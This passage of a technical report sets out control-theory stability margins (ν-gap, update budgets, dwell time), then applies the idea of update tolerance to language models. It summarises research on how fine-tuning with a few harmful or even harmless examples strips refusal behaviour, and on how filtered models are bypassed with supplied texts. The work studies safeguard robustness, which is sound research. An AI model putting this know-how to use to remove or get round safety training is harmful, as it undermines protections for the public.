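To say how different two controllers may be, engineers need a margin and a measure of change in the same units. Write $P$ for the plant's response at a frequency $\omega$ and $C$ for the controller's, so that $L = PC$. For a loop with one channel, the generalised stability margin is

$$b(P,C) = \min_\omega \frac{|1+PC|}{\sqrt{1+|P|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C|^2}},$$

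or zero if the loop is unstable. The numerator is the distance from $L$ to −1, and the denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1. A margin of $b$ guarantees that the gain can vary by a factor of $(1+b)/(1-b)$ in either direction, or the phase by $2\arcsin b$. MathWorks' *ncfmargin* page, from the manual of a widely used engineering program, gives 0.3 as the level above which robustness is generally good. That corresponds to at least 5.4 dB and 35°.

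The measure of change is the ν-gap (nu-gap), which the control theorist Glenn Vinnicombe introduced:

$$\delta_\nu(C_1,C_2) = \max_\omega \frac{|C_1-C_2|}{\sqrt{1+|C_1|^2}\,\sqrt{1+|C_2|^2}}.$$

The gap also runs from 0, for identical controllers, to 1. The formula applies only if the two controllers pass a winding-number test; otherwise the gap is 1. The test compares the number of times a curve computed from the two controllers' responses circles zero with their numbers of unstable poles. *A model reference approach to safe controller changes in iterative identification* (Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson, 2006) sets out the test in full. Without the test, two controllers could look close at every frequency even though only one of them stabilises the plant.

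*Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric* (2026) explains the formula geometrically by wrapping the complex plane around a sphere of diameter 1, so that every complex number becomes a point on the surface. The ν-gap is the largest straight-line distance, over all frequencies, between the points for $C_1$ and $C_2$. A loop reaches the edge of stability when $PC = -1$, or $P = -1/C$, and the margin $b$ is the smallest distance between the points for $P$ and $-1/C$. Replacing the controller moves $-1/C$ as far as it moves $C$, so the margin cannot shrink by more than the ν-gap between the old and new controllers.

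To make this exact, convert distances to angles. A straight line of length $d$ between two points on the sphere spans an angle of $2\arcsin d$ at the centre, and angles obey the triangle inequality. This gives

$$\arcsin b(P,C_2) \;\ge\; \arcsin b(P,C_1) - \arcsin \delta_\nu(C_1,C_2),$$

the guarantee that Robert Bitmead presents in his 2004 slides, *Iterative modeling & control design*. If the gap is smaller than the old margin, the new loop is stable.

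The formula for $b$ is symmetric in $P$ and $C$, so $b$ is both a version margin against changes in the plant and an update tolerance against changes in the controller, with both changes measured by the ν-gap. The dish motor's gain margin also covered both kinds of change, but only as a special case. The ν-gap compares how controllers respond rather than their parameters, so two networks that compute the same function have a gap of zero, however far apart they are in weight space.

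For the dish, with $P = 1/(s(s+1)^2)$ and $C = k$, the margin $b$ is 0.284 at $k = 0.5$. The gap between $k = 0.5$ and $k = 1.2$ is 0.401, so the inequality could not have been used to approve that retraining in advance. It guarantees stability only up to about $k = 0.93$, whereas the loop is stable up to 2. At $k = 1.2$, $b$ is 0.115.

Both quantities depend on the units. If the engineer measures the dish's angle in degrees instead of radians, $P$ grows by a factor of 57.3 and $C$ shrinks by the same factor. The loop is the same, but $b$ drops from 0.284 to 0.0065. Engineers therefore have to scale the signals sensibly before they calculate $b$, and a value quoted without the scaling is hard to interpret. The choice of distance also matters. Douma, Van den Hof and Bosgra compared several distances, including the ν-gap, to find which leaves the most freedom to retune a controller.

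### The update budget

Suppose a loop starts with $b = 0.4$ and each update has a gap of 0.1 from the previous version. Since $\arcsin 0.4$ is 23.6° and $\arcsin 0.1$ is 5.7°, the inequality starts at 23.6° and subtracts 5.7° for each update.

| Updates | Guaranteed $b$ | Guaranteed gain margin | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 7.4 dB | 47° |
| 1 | 0.31 | 5.5 dB | 36° |
| 2 | 0.21 | 3.7 dB | 24° |
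| 3 | 0.11 | 1.9 dB | 13° |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.2 dB | 1° |
| 5 | none | none | none |

Stability is guaranteed for up to four updates. A 6 dB margin is not guaranteed after even one update, and $b$ is guaranteed to stay above 0.3 only through the first.

The table assumes that every update moves the controller straight towards instability, at the frequency where the loop's margin is smallest. An update in another direction uses less of the margin, and some updates increase it. Measuring $b$ again replaces the worst-case estimate with the actual value. If engineers measure the loop after the fourth update and find $b = 0.35$, they can make three more updates of the same size before measuring again. If they find $b = 0.05$, even one more update is not guaranteed to be safe.

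Comparing the current controller with the baseline can also recover some of the budget, as long as the plant has not changed. If the four updates partly cancelled and the current controller is only 0.15 from the baseline, $b$ is still at least 0.26.

The inequality is also pessimistic because it compares the largest gap at any frequency with the smallest margin at any frequency, even if the two occur at widely separated frequencies. Lecchini and colleagues use a version of the theorem that compares gap and margin frequency by frequency, so a large change where the margin is also large does not count against the update. The single-number bound can be loose even for small changes. In an example from MathWorks, the plant in a loop with $b = 0.196$ changes by 0.139. The guaranteed margin afterwards is 0.058, but the true margin is about 0.10. *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric* (2025)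 develops a probabilistic alternative to the worst-case guarantee.

### Cautious redesign

In the 1990s, control engineers developed a cycle now known as iterative identification and control. They fitted a model to data from the running loop, designed a better controller for the model, installed it, and recorded new data. The cycle's weakness is that the data describe the plant under the old controller. Lecchini and colleagues explain that a model can reproduce that loop closely and still be wrong about how the plant will behave under a new controller. The new controller may have excellent margins on the model but make the real plant unstable.

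Anderson and Gevers (1998), in *Fundamental Problems in Adaptive Control*, proposed using Vinnicombe's metric to limit each adjustment to the controller. One problem they wanted to solve was transient instability, where signals become extremely large before the controller has converged on good parameters. Kosut (2001) compares the cautious approach to learning to windsurf, in which a beginner starts with gentle corrections and tightens them with experience.

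Bitmead's slides describe the cycle at a sugar mill. The engineers modelled the mill from data recorded under its existing controller and designed a replacement. The signals under the replacement varied much more than the model had predicted. Fitting a new model is expensive, so they used the mismatch at each frequency to reweight the design, and adjusted the controller twice. Then they fitted a second model, designed another controller, adjusted it once and stopped. Bitmead warns that performance alone is a poor guide to the size of an adjustment, and recommends tracking $b$ alongside it.

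Lecchini and colleagues turned this caution into a rule that allows for errors in the model. Let $\rho(\omega)$ be the margin at frequency $\omega$ that the model predicts for the current controller, so that $b$ is its smallest value. Suppose the error in modelling the current loop is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of $\rho$, and the designer will accept losing a fraction $\eta$ of it. The change is safe if, at every frequency, the distance between the two controllers is at most

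$$(\eta - \varepsilon)\,\rho(\omega),$$

provided the new controller also stabilises the model. The model's error may already account for a loss of $\varepsilon\rho$, and the update can use the rest of the allowance, so the real loop keeps at least $(1-\eta)\rho$.

In their simulated example, $\varepsilon$ was almost 30% at high frequencies and they set $\eta$ at 50%, which left only about 20% of the margin for the update there. The controller they wanted, designed for a faster response, failed the test. So they mixed its predicted response with the current loop's response at each frequency and designed a controller for this intermediate target. The intermediate controller passed and also performed better on the simulated plant, although the method guaranteed only a stability margin. Guaranteeing better performance in advance required a far more accurate model, with an error of about 0.5%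 of the margin at high frequencies.

### Testing a controller before connecting it

Engineers can also find the current controller's margin, $b$, without a model. They inject test signals at the plant's input and output and measure how strongly the loop amplifies them. The largest combined amplification is $1/b$. *Stability assessment for cautious iterative controller tuning* (2004) presents a model-free test for proposed controllers. The test uses data from the current loop and guarantees that any controller that passes will stabilise the actual plant.

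Dehghani, Lecchini-Visintini and colleagues (2009), in *Validating Controllers for Internal Stability Utilizing Closed-Loop Data*, developed a test that needs less data when the update is small. In the simplest case, with stable controllers and one channel, engineers add a test signal $r$ to the input of the plant while the old controller $C_0$ runs the loop. They feed the recorded output $y$ through the new controller $C_1$ on a computer, without connecting it to the plant, and add the result to the recorded input $u$. The response from $r$ to this sum is

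$$Q = \frac{1+PC_1}{1+PC_0} = 1 + \frac{P(C_1-C_0)}{1+PC_0}.$$

The old loop is stable, so the new one is stable exactly when the phase of $Q$ has no net change between zero and infinite frequency. For the dish, an update from $k = 0.5$ to 1.2 passes this test, but an update to 2.5 fails because the phase ends a full turn behind where it started.

Engineers can stop measuring at the frequency above which the second term in $Q$ stays smaller than one, because $Q$ cannot circle zero beyond that point. A small controller change makes that term small, so they can stop at a lower frequency. Dehghani and colleagues could have reached the same conclusion in one of their simulations with errors of about 3 dB and 30° in the measured response.

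They also describe a quicker check, which applies a step and uses only the value where $Q$ settles. The wrong sign rules out the new controller, but the correct sign does not guarantee stability. For the dish, the value is $k_1/k_0$, which is positive even for the unstable update to 2.5.

Manzoni and Lovera (2026), in *SC-BO*, argue that experiments alone cannot certify that a controller meets stability requirements. They use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses the next settings to try based on earlier trials. Its "safe" variants learn from data which settings to avoid, but do not formally certify stability. Manzoni and Lovera therefore check each candidate's disk margin on a model before trying it, and replace any that fails with a nearby one that passes. In a quadrotor simulator, this improved performance, and every controller tried met the margin requirement.

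Their objection is convincing against methods that infer stability from the size or frequency of the measured oscillations. It is weaker against Dehghani and colleagues' test, which proves stability. But that proof assumes that the plant is linear and does not change with time, and that engineers know at least roughly the frequency above which the loop hardly responds. These assumptions partly replace a model, and the data cannot fully confirm them.

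### Two stable controllers that are unstable together

All these tests concern a loop that keeps its new controller. Engineers who switch repeatedly between controllers face another danger, because the loop can become unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Take a plant with two states, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two controllers that give the closed loops $\dot x = A_1x$ and $\dot x = A_2x$, where

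$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 1 \\ -4 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.1 & 4 \\ -1 & -0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices have eigenvalues $-0.1 \pm 2j$. Under either controller, the state spirals in to zero and shrinks by 27% per turn, which takes 3.14 seconds. But the first controller's spiral is twice as long in the $x_2$ direction as in the $x_1$ direction, while the second's is twice as long in the $x_1$ direction.

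The state starts at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 0$ under the first controller. A quarter-turn later, after 0.785 seconds, it is on the $x_2$ axis at a distance of 1.85 from the origin, compared with 2 if there were no decay. The second controller then takes over, and in the next quarter-turn its spiral carries the state back to the $x_1$ axis and increases the distance by the same factor, to 3.42. If the switching continues at every quarter-turn, the distance grows almost twelvefold per turn. Frozen-system margins would not reveal this problem, because each loop is stable on its own.

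### Average dwell time

Waiting longer between switches solves this, because each loop then has time to shrink the state by more than the next switch can stretch it. Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that it is enough to wait long enough on average. They allow at most

$$N_0 + \frac{t}{\tau}$$

switches in any period of length $t$. Here $\tau$ is the average dwell time, and the chatter bound $N_0$ allows for occasional bursts. Their theorem covers any closed and bounded set of linear systems whose states all decay at some minimum rate. For every such set, some finite $\tau$ makes the switched system exponentially stable, whatever the chatter bound.

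The required time follows from the Lyapunov functions, the energy-like quantities that also appear in proofs for adaptive control. Give each loop its own function $V$. While that loop runs, $V$ decays at a rate of at least $r$ per second. At a switch the state does not jump, but the next loop measures it with a different function, whose value may be up to $\mu$ times larger. After $t$ seconds,

$$V(t) \le \mu^{N_0}\, e^{\left(\frac{\ln\mu}{\tau} - r\right)t}\, V(0),$$

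which shrinks to zero if $\tau > \ln\mu / r$.

If the function decays at 0.5 per second between switches and each switch can multiply it by 3, the switches must average more than $\ln 3/0.5 \approx 2.2$ seconds apart. An average of 4.4 seconds leaves a net decay of 0.25 per second. Bursts of switches do not change this minimum average, but with $N_0 = 5$ they can temporarily raise the function to 243 times its starting value.

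For the two matrices above, suitable functions are $4x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + 4x_2^2$. These give $\mu = 4$ and a decay rate of 0.2, so the required average time between switches is 6.9 seconds. This bound is only slightly pessimistic, because the state still grows by 15% per switch if switches occur every 5.5 seconds, again with the state on an axis each time.

A minimum average time between switches is a more useful requirement than a fixed minimum wait when a supervisor, a program that chooses among several candidate controllers, has just picked a bad one. With a fixed wait, the bad controller stays in the loop, and the state of a nonlinear plant could grow without limit before the wait ends. Hespanha and Morse analyse a supervisor that scores each candidate on its recent prediction errors and switches only when another candidate's score is better by a factor of $1+h$. With $m$ candidates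 and scores that forget old squared errors at a rate of $2\lambda$, the average time between switches, called the average dwell time, is at least $\ln(1+h)/(2\lambda m)$. For five candidates, $\lambda = 0.01$ per second and $h = 1$, this lower bound is 6.9 seconds. A larger $h$ makes switching rarer but keeps a mediocre controller in place for longer.

### Frequent small updates and rare large ones

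Under the condition $\ln\mu < r\tau$, more frequent updates must be smaller. If a controller learns online and changes its parameters a hundred times per second, with a decay rate of 0.5 per second, each update can raise the Lyapunov function by no more than about 0.5%. Larger steps might still be harmless, but this argument would not prove it, so the designer would have to analyse the learning rule together with the loop, as in adaptive control.

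A fast loop updated nightly will almost always meet the condition. Even if a switch could multiply the function by a million, 28 seconds between switches would be enough at the same decay rate. Each update still has to produce a stable loop with an adequate margin, and engineers should install it at a quiet moment because the state may swing more widely just after the switch.

How often a controller can be switched safely depends on the plant. In a large heated reservoir where the function decays at 0.5 per day and a switch can triple it, the switches must average more than 2.2 days apart. Nightly updates would not meet this condition, but weekly ones would.

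## How far can a language model be fine-tuned before it loses its safety behaviour?

Language models have no established equivalent of the ν-gap, which compares controllers by their responses. Researchers measure an update to a language model either by how far its parameters moved or by how much training it took, and the same update can be large by one measure and small by the other.

The safety behaviour studied is usually refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, then test them on a fixed list of such requests. The attack success rate is the share of these requests that the model complies with, so lower is safer. The update tolerance is the length of the shortest parameter change that raises this rate above a chosen threshold. The parameter space has billions of dimensions, so experiments can test only some directions of change.

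### The safety basin

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tried directions at random. They took four open chat models with seven or eight billion parameters each, moved the parameters $\theta$ step by step along a random direction $\hat d$, and measured the attack success rate of each modified model $\theta + \alpha \hat d$ on 80 harmful requests. In each layer $i$, they scaled the direction to the size of that layer's own parameters:

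$$\hat d_i = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}\,\|\theta_i\| .$$

At $\alpha = 0.1$, each layer's weights move by 10% of their norm. Unlike plain distance, this measure doesn't change when a developer scales one layer up and the next one down to compensate.

Peng and colleagues found a region around each model, which they call the safety basin, where the attack success rate hardly changed. At the edge of the basin, the rate rose almost in a single step. Earlier work had suggested that almost any small change would do damage, because other researchers had broken such models' refusals with a handful of training examples. The basin also appeared with a different set of requests and a different way of judging the answers, and it was wider in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 than in the 7-billion one.

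They summarise the basin in a score called VISAGE. With $S(\alpha)$ as the attack success rate in percent,

$$\text{VISAGE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim U(-0.5,\,0.5)}\big[100 - S(\alpha)\big] \quad \text{over points where } S(\alpha) < 100 ,$$

averaged over three random directions. LLaMA2-7B-chat, a chat model from Meta, scores 85.32.

VISAGE does not measure a margin in the sense of the smallest perturbation that breaks a model's safety behaviour. Read literally, the condition leaves out every point where all attacks succeed, so the score does not depend on the basin's width. For example, two models that refuse everything inside their basins and nothing outside would both score 100, even if one basin ended at $\alpha = 0.1$ and the other at $\alpha = 0.4$. Peng and colleagues describe VISAGE as an average depth and leave measures of width to future work.

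The way they count attacks also blurs the edge. Their detector looks for refusal phrases, and any answer without one counts as a successful attack. At $\alpha = -0.25$ along one direction, LLaMA2 fluently answered a request for a tutorial on computer viruses, which is a real loss of safety. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it produced gibberish, which the detector would count in the same way. (At $\alpha = 0.25$, on the other side, it still refused.)

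The score also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions usually placed before a chat model's conversation. Removing it cut the VISAGE score of one Mistral model from 74.11 to 20.78, but lowered LLaMA2's only from 85.32 to 80.68. So anyone who quotes a model's tolerance has to say which system prompt it ran with.

### Ten harmful examples

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned two of the models on harmful examples and tested them on 520 requests.

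| Harmful training examples | LLaMA2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| 100 | 95.4% | 96.7% |

Mixing 100 safe examples in with the 100 harmful ones kept LLaMA2's attack success rate at 0.2%. A plot of the training runs in weight space showed that the run on harmful examples alone left the basin, while the mixed run stayed inside it.

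LLaMA2 has a higher VISAGE score than Vicuna-7B-v1.5 and was slightly safer after each round of harmful training, and Peng and colleagues conclude that VISAGE measures the risk of fine-tuning in advance. The evidence is thin because they fine-tuned only two models, and a random ranking of two models would be correct half the time. LLaMA2 was also safer before the training. The article gives two VISAGE scores for Vicuna, 73.26 and 77.37, without explaining the difference. That 4-point gap is large compared with the 8 to 12 points between the two models.

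Fine-tuning on ten examples was enough to remove refusal, even though random changes to every layer left it intact. Either the fine-tuning moves the parameters much further than the random changes did, or the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

### Random, worst-case and trained directions

How far a language model can be fine-tuned before it loses its safety behaviour depends on the direction in which its weights change. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of direction and measured safety, general knowledge, mathematics and coding. Most of their experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open chat model from Alibaba.

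Their random directions are Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ on every parameter, without the scaling by layer that Peng and colleagues used. The mathematics score of Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 0.84 up to $\sigma = 0.0015$. Its coding score fell from 0.88 without noise to 0.80 at $\sigma = 0.003$, 0.54 at 0.0045 and zero at 0.006. Larger models tolerated more noise. The basins of the 32-billion-parameter model were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7-billion-parameter model, and the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, had almost none.

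Peng and colleagues had found basins only for safety, with general ability declining gradually from the start. Chen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to scoring. A score based on the probability that a model assigns to the right answer changes smoothly with noise, while a score that counts right and wrong answers stays flat until the probabilities have shifted enough to change the output. They argue that the basin is more than this threshold effect, because noisy versions of Qwen2.5-7B worded a refusal differently but still refused. Even if they are right, the threshold effect means that a flat attack success rate does not show that a model is still far from the edge, just as good tracking did not show that an adaptive loop had kept its gain margin.

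Next they used an optimiser to find the worst direction, keeping the change the same length as the random noise. In every model, every ability collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

Fine-tuning fell in between, depending on the data. Chen and colleagues moved a model's parameters various distances forwards and backwards along the direction in which a training run had changed them. Along the direction towards an official, further-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, safety changed much as it did under random noise. The safety basin, the range over which the model stayed safe, was narrower along the direction of a run on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions with answers. For a short run on harmful examples, safety collapsed early, but mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. Training on code with hidden security flaws also gave a narrower safety basin than training on sound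 code, but general knowledge showed no such difference.

### What a 99% confidence test can establish

No one can test every random direction, so Chen and colleagues tested a sample and used the Clopper–Pearson method to calculate a lower limit on the share of all directions that leave the safety score unchanged. If all $n$ sampled directions leave it unchanged, the lower limit at 99% confidence (with the remaining 1% split equally between the two tails) is $0.005^{1/n}$. A sample of 51 directions that all leave the score unchanged is therefore enough to claim that at least 90% of all directions do. With a sample of 100,000, they report that more than 90% of directions leave the safety score of Qwen2.5-7B exactly unchanged at $\sigma = 0.01$, and more than 65% at $\sigma = 0.02$.

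These noise levels are hard to reconcile with the rest of the article, where the safety score stays constant only up to 0.001 and the coding score is zero by 0.006. The article also gives the noise level for its later guarantee as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another. The scale may be off by a factor of ten somewhere.

Even with the scale settled, the test would say little about fine-tuning. A random direction in a space with 7.6 billion dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction. Noise with $\sigma = 0.003$ moves the parameters a total distance of

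$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.003 \times \sqrt{7.6 \times 10^9} \approx 260 ,$$

but its component along any one chosen direction is typically only 0.003. Suppose that refusal fails as soon as the parameters move 0.01 along one harmful direction. Random noise would cross that line about four times in 10,000 tries, so almost every test would pass. A training run that followed the harmful direction would need to travel only 0.01. Training follows the gradient of its loss, so it does not choose directions at random, and "90% of directions are safe" is compatible with every training run being harmful.

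The distances that Chen and colleagues measured from the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B bear this out.

| Destination | Distance |
|---|---|
| After training on harmful examples | 0.071 |
| After training on Alpaca, small steps | 0.25 |
| After training on Alpaca, larger steps | 3.14 |
| The base model, before chat training | 26 |
| An official further-trained version | 152 |
| Random noise, $\sigma = 0.003$ | about 260 |
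| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a separately trained model | 1,821 |

The harmful run moved the least, about 2,000 times less than the official update. Chen and colleagues take the length of the noise (251 by their count) as the size of the basin, and conclude that common fine-tuning stays inside it. But the base model, which lacks the chat model's safety training, is only 26 away. When Peng and colleagues moved LLaMA2's weights in a straight line from the chat model to the base model, the attack success rate rose steeply. The update tolerance for refusal is therefore very probably below 26, and possibly far below, however much random noise the model can withstand.

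### A guarantee for the noisy model

Randomised smoothing gives a bound that holds in every direction, including the worst. Researchers developed it to protect classifiers against altered inputs, and Chen and colleagues apply it to parameters. Let $S(\theta)$ be a benchmark score between 0 and 1, and define the smoothed score as its average over noisy copies of the model:

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[S(\theta + \varepsilon)\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

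Suppose that $g(\theta_0) = p$ before an update that moves the parameters a distance $D$ to $\theta_1$. The noisy copies form one cloud of points around $\theta_0$ and another around $\theta_1$. When $D$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the clouds overlap heavily, so if most copies in the old cloud do well, many in the new one must too.

To find the lowest possible score after the update, imagine an adversary who designs the benchmark. It must give an average of $p$ over the old cloud and as little as possible over the new one. The adversary should therefore put the failures where the new cloud is densest relative to the old. Let $t$ be how far a point lies from $\theta_0$ in the direction of the update. The logarithm of the ratio of the new density to the old is

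$$\frac{2tD - D^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

which grows with $t$ and depends on nothing else. So the worst benchmark scores 1 wherever $t$ is below some cutoff and 0 above it. In the old cloud, $t$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, so an average of $p$ requires a cutoff of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the new cloud the mean of $t$ is $D$, and the share of points below the same cutoff gives the bound:

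$$g(\theta_1) \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right).$$

Chen and colleagues report a smoothed safety score of at least 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B at $\sigma = 0.003$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 1.28$, the guaranteed score is 0.83 after an update of length 0.001 and 0.73 after one of length 0.002. It falls to 0.5 at a length of $1.28 \times 0.003 \approx 0.0038$. A score of 0.5 on a list of harmful requests means the model refuses half of them, which few developers would accept. Chen and colleagues list 0.01 as the edge of the guaranteed region, but the formula gives a guaranteed score of only 0.02 there.

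The noise has a length of about 260, almost 70,000 times the guaranteed distance of 0.0038. The two numbers are consistent because the noise is only about 0.003 in any single direction, while the bound has to cover an update entirely in the worst direction. Even the shortest training run in the table, at 0.071, is far outside the guarantee. The guarantee would cover that run only if the model kept its score of 0.9 under noise of 0.055, nine times the level at which its coding score was zero. If the correct noise level is 0.03, the guaranteed distance rises to 0.038, still only about half the distance of that run.

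We cannot improve the bound without further facts about the network, because the adversary's benchmark attains it exactly. Proofs of this kind therefore need information about the network's internals to certify a larger region of weight space.

More important, the bound guarantees only the average score over noisy copies of the updated model, not the score of the updated model itself, which is what a developer would normally release. A developer could release one noisy copy instead, and Chen and colleagues found that a single copy scored about as well as the average of many. But an average of 0.9 still allows one copy in five to score 0.5 if the others score 1. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem that limits such variation, but it requires the score to change at a bounded rate as the parameters change, so it does not cover a score that counts right and wrong answers, which changes in jumps.

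Chen and colleagues also extend the bound to changes in the input. A small change to the numbers that represent a word has the same effect on the first layer as some small change to that layer's parameters, so tolerance of parameter changes implies some tolerance of input changes. They call this a heuristic. It covers swaps between words or symbols with very similar representations but, as they acknowledge, not attacks that change how the text is split into units.

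### Enlarging the basin with noise

If basins matter, developers could train for wide ones. Chen and colleagues add fresh Gaussian noise to the parameters before each training step, calculate the gradient for the noisy model, and apply it to the parameters without the noise. The optimiser then favours regions where the whole neighbourhood does well. They used this method to train a small language model with 127 million parameters, then fine-tuned it on other data and measured its loss on the original kind of text. (The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next piece of text, so lower is better.)

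| Loss on the original text | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 3.05 | 3.11 |
| With random noise, $\sigma = 0.035$ | 7.41 | 3.52 |
| After fine-tuning on web text | 8.53 | 6.69 |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 7.64 | 4.57 |
| After fine-tuning on code | 8.07 | 5.18 |

The fine-tuning rows show the largest distance tested. Training with noise made the model slightly worse at the start but reduced forgetting in every row. The model learned new material at nearly the same rate as one trained without noise.

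Chen and colleagues argue that random noise is an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning, because training that aims to improve a model should hurt it less than noise does. Their results contradict this when noise and fine-tuning move the parameters equally far. The fine-tuning runs in the table moved the parameters a hundredth as far as the noise did, and the run on web text still did more damage than the noise. Random noise would hardly have changed the loss at the distance of those runs.

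Models that tolerate more noise still tend to forget less, but the two are less closely matched than the "strict correspondence" they describe. A light form of dropout, another technique that injects noise during training, came third of six methods under random noise and last after fine-tuning on web text, mathematics or code. They did not test whether wider basins preserve refusal, and they point out that results from a network of this size cannot establish what happens in large ones.

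### One hundred harmless examples

A model can lose its safety behaviour even when the fine-tuning data contains nothing harmful. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an eight-billion-parameter chat model, on ordinary examples from Alpaca without harmful content or refusals. Before this fine-tuning, they gave some copies extra safety training, using methods that included direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to prefer the better one.

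| Safety training before the update | Attack success before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model's only | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| 256 extra examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| About 10,000 extra examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO | 0% | 66.96% | 67.88% |

All four versions failed, and for the DPO version, 5,000 examples did barely more damage than 100. The same happened with Qwen2.5-7B and with a second set of harmless data. The model with 256 extra safety examples started at 0% and ended up worse than the original, so a score of 0% before the update did not show that a model would tolerate it.

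Guo and colleagues describe the accompanying loss of general ability as mild, which is accurate for some tests but understates the loss on others. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the version with 10,000 extra safety examples fell from 63% to 47% after 100 training examples and to 28% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The training settings were evidently harsh. With LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones, the same version reached only 11% attack success after 100 examples and 31% after 5,000, and its MMLU score hardly changed. The figure of 100 examples therefore depends on both the model and the training method.

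Conflict between the fine-tuning examples and the safety training makes the damage worse but is not necessary for it. People often attribute the damage to a few examples that conflict directly with the safety training, but when Guo and colleagues chose the 100 examples that conflicted with it least, attacks still succeeded more than 52% of the time in every case.

Their explanation uses curvature. For a small update $\Delta\theta$, refusal behaviour changes by roughly $\tfrac12 \Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta$, where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) measures how sensitive the model's answers are to each direction. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a change of size $c$ needs an update of length $\sqrt{2c/\lambda}$, so a hundredfold drop in $\lambda$ makes the tolerated update ten times longer. They found such a drop in most layers after safety training. After fine-tuning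 on 100 harmless examples, the largest eigenvalue in one part of the final layer rose by a factor of 11.2, which would make the tolerated update there 3.3 times shorter. The corresponding rise for a science quiz, used for comparison, was only a factor of 1.2.

They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that the update disturbs the last few layers, which turn this recognition into a refusal. They looked at which words were favoured at each layer of the damaged model and saw that the tendency to refuse still built up, but the tendency to comply overtook it.

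The curvature results support this less firmly than they seem to. Safety training had made the models about a hundred times flatter, yet they still collapsed, so curvature before the update did not predict the damage. Guo and colleagues estimate $F$ from the gradients of the refusal's log-probability, which shrink as a refusal becomes nearly certain. Part of the drop in curvature, and part of its later rise, may therefore reflect how confidently each model refuses. In another experiment, they copied the safe model's internal state after the final layer into the damaged model and recovered 96.9% of the preference for refusing. That state feeds almost directly into the choice of the first word, so copying it would restore the preference wherever the damage began. Copying the state after earlier layers recovered less, which is more informative.

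The recovery experiments are more convincing. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 did so after fine-tuning on 5,000. Even without further training, making the model begin its answer with a short apology cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. An apology contains no information about what is harmful, so the damaged models must have kept most of that knowledge. Guo and colleagues report these recoveries only for models whose extra safety training used example refusals, and not for the DPO version. The speed of recovery also bears on how much fine-tuning a model can tolerate, because if ten examples are enough to either destroy or restore refusal, the safe and unsafe versions must lie close together.

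### Tolerance in steps and tokens

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its developer publishes the parameters, so the useful measure of a safeguard is how much training it takes to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning could consistently undo earlier safeguards for such models within several hundred training steps (each step is one adjustment of the parameters), and often far fewer.

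"Deep Ignorance" describes models with 6.9 billion parameters that were trained from scratch on data filtered to remove documents that touched on biological threats. The stricter of two filters removed 8 to 9% of the documents, with no detected loss in unrelated abilities. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the kind of text that had been removed, the models showed substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (pieces of text, roughly the length of a short word), more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood.

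Fine-tuning on harmless data made no difference to the filtered models either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method applied after training that scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material.

This tolerance concerns a different property from refusal. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge, and a model can lack knowledge of a subject without ever refusing to discuss it. This distinction probably explains much of the difference in tolerance, because fine-tuning only has to redirect existing abilities to remove refusals, but it has to teach the model any knowledge it lacks.

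O'Brien and colleagues also bypassed the filtering without updating the models. When they gave the filtered models a text containing the answer, the models used it. In this report's terms, filtering gave a large update tolerance but left the version margin small, because changing the input was enough. Adding circuit breaking helped against supplied texts, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied text together.

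A result such as 10,000 steps applies only to the training procedures that were tested, and a better procedure might remove the safety behaviour sooner. It is also hard to convert between examples, steps and distance. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, 100 examples amounted to 25 steps and 5,000 examples to 1,250. In Chen and colleagues' table, two runs on Alpaca ended up at distances of 0.25 and 3.14 only because their step sizes differed. Comparing two safeguards by the number of examples they withstand therefore requires using the same training settings for both.

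### Which measure predicts what

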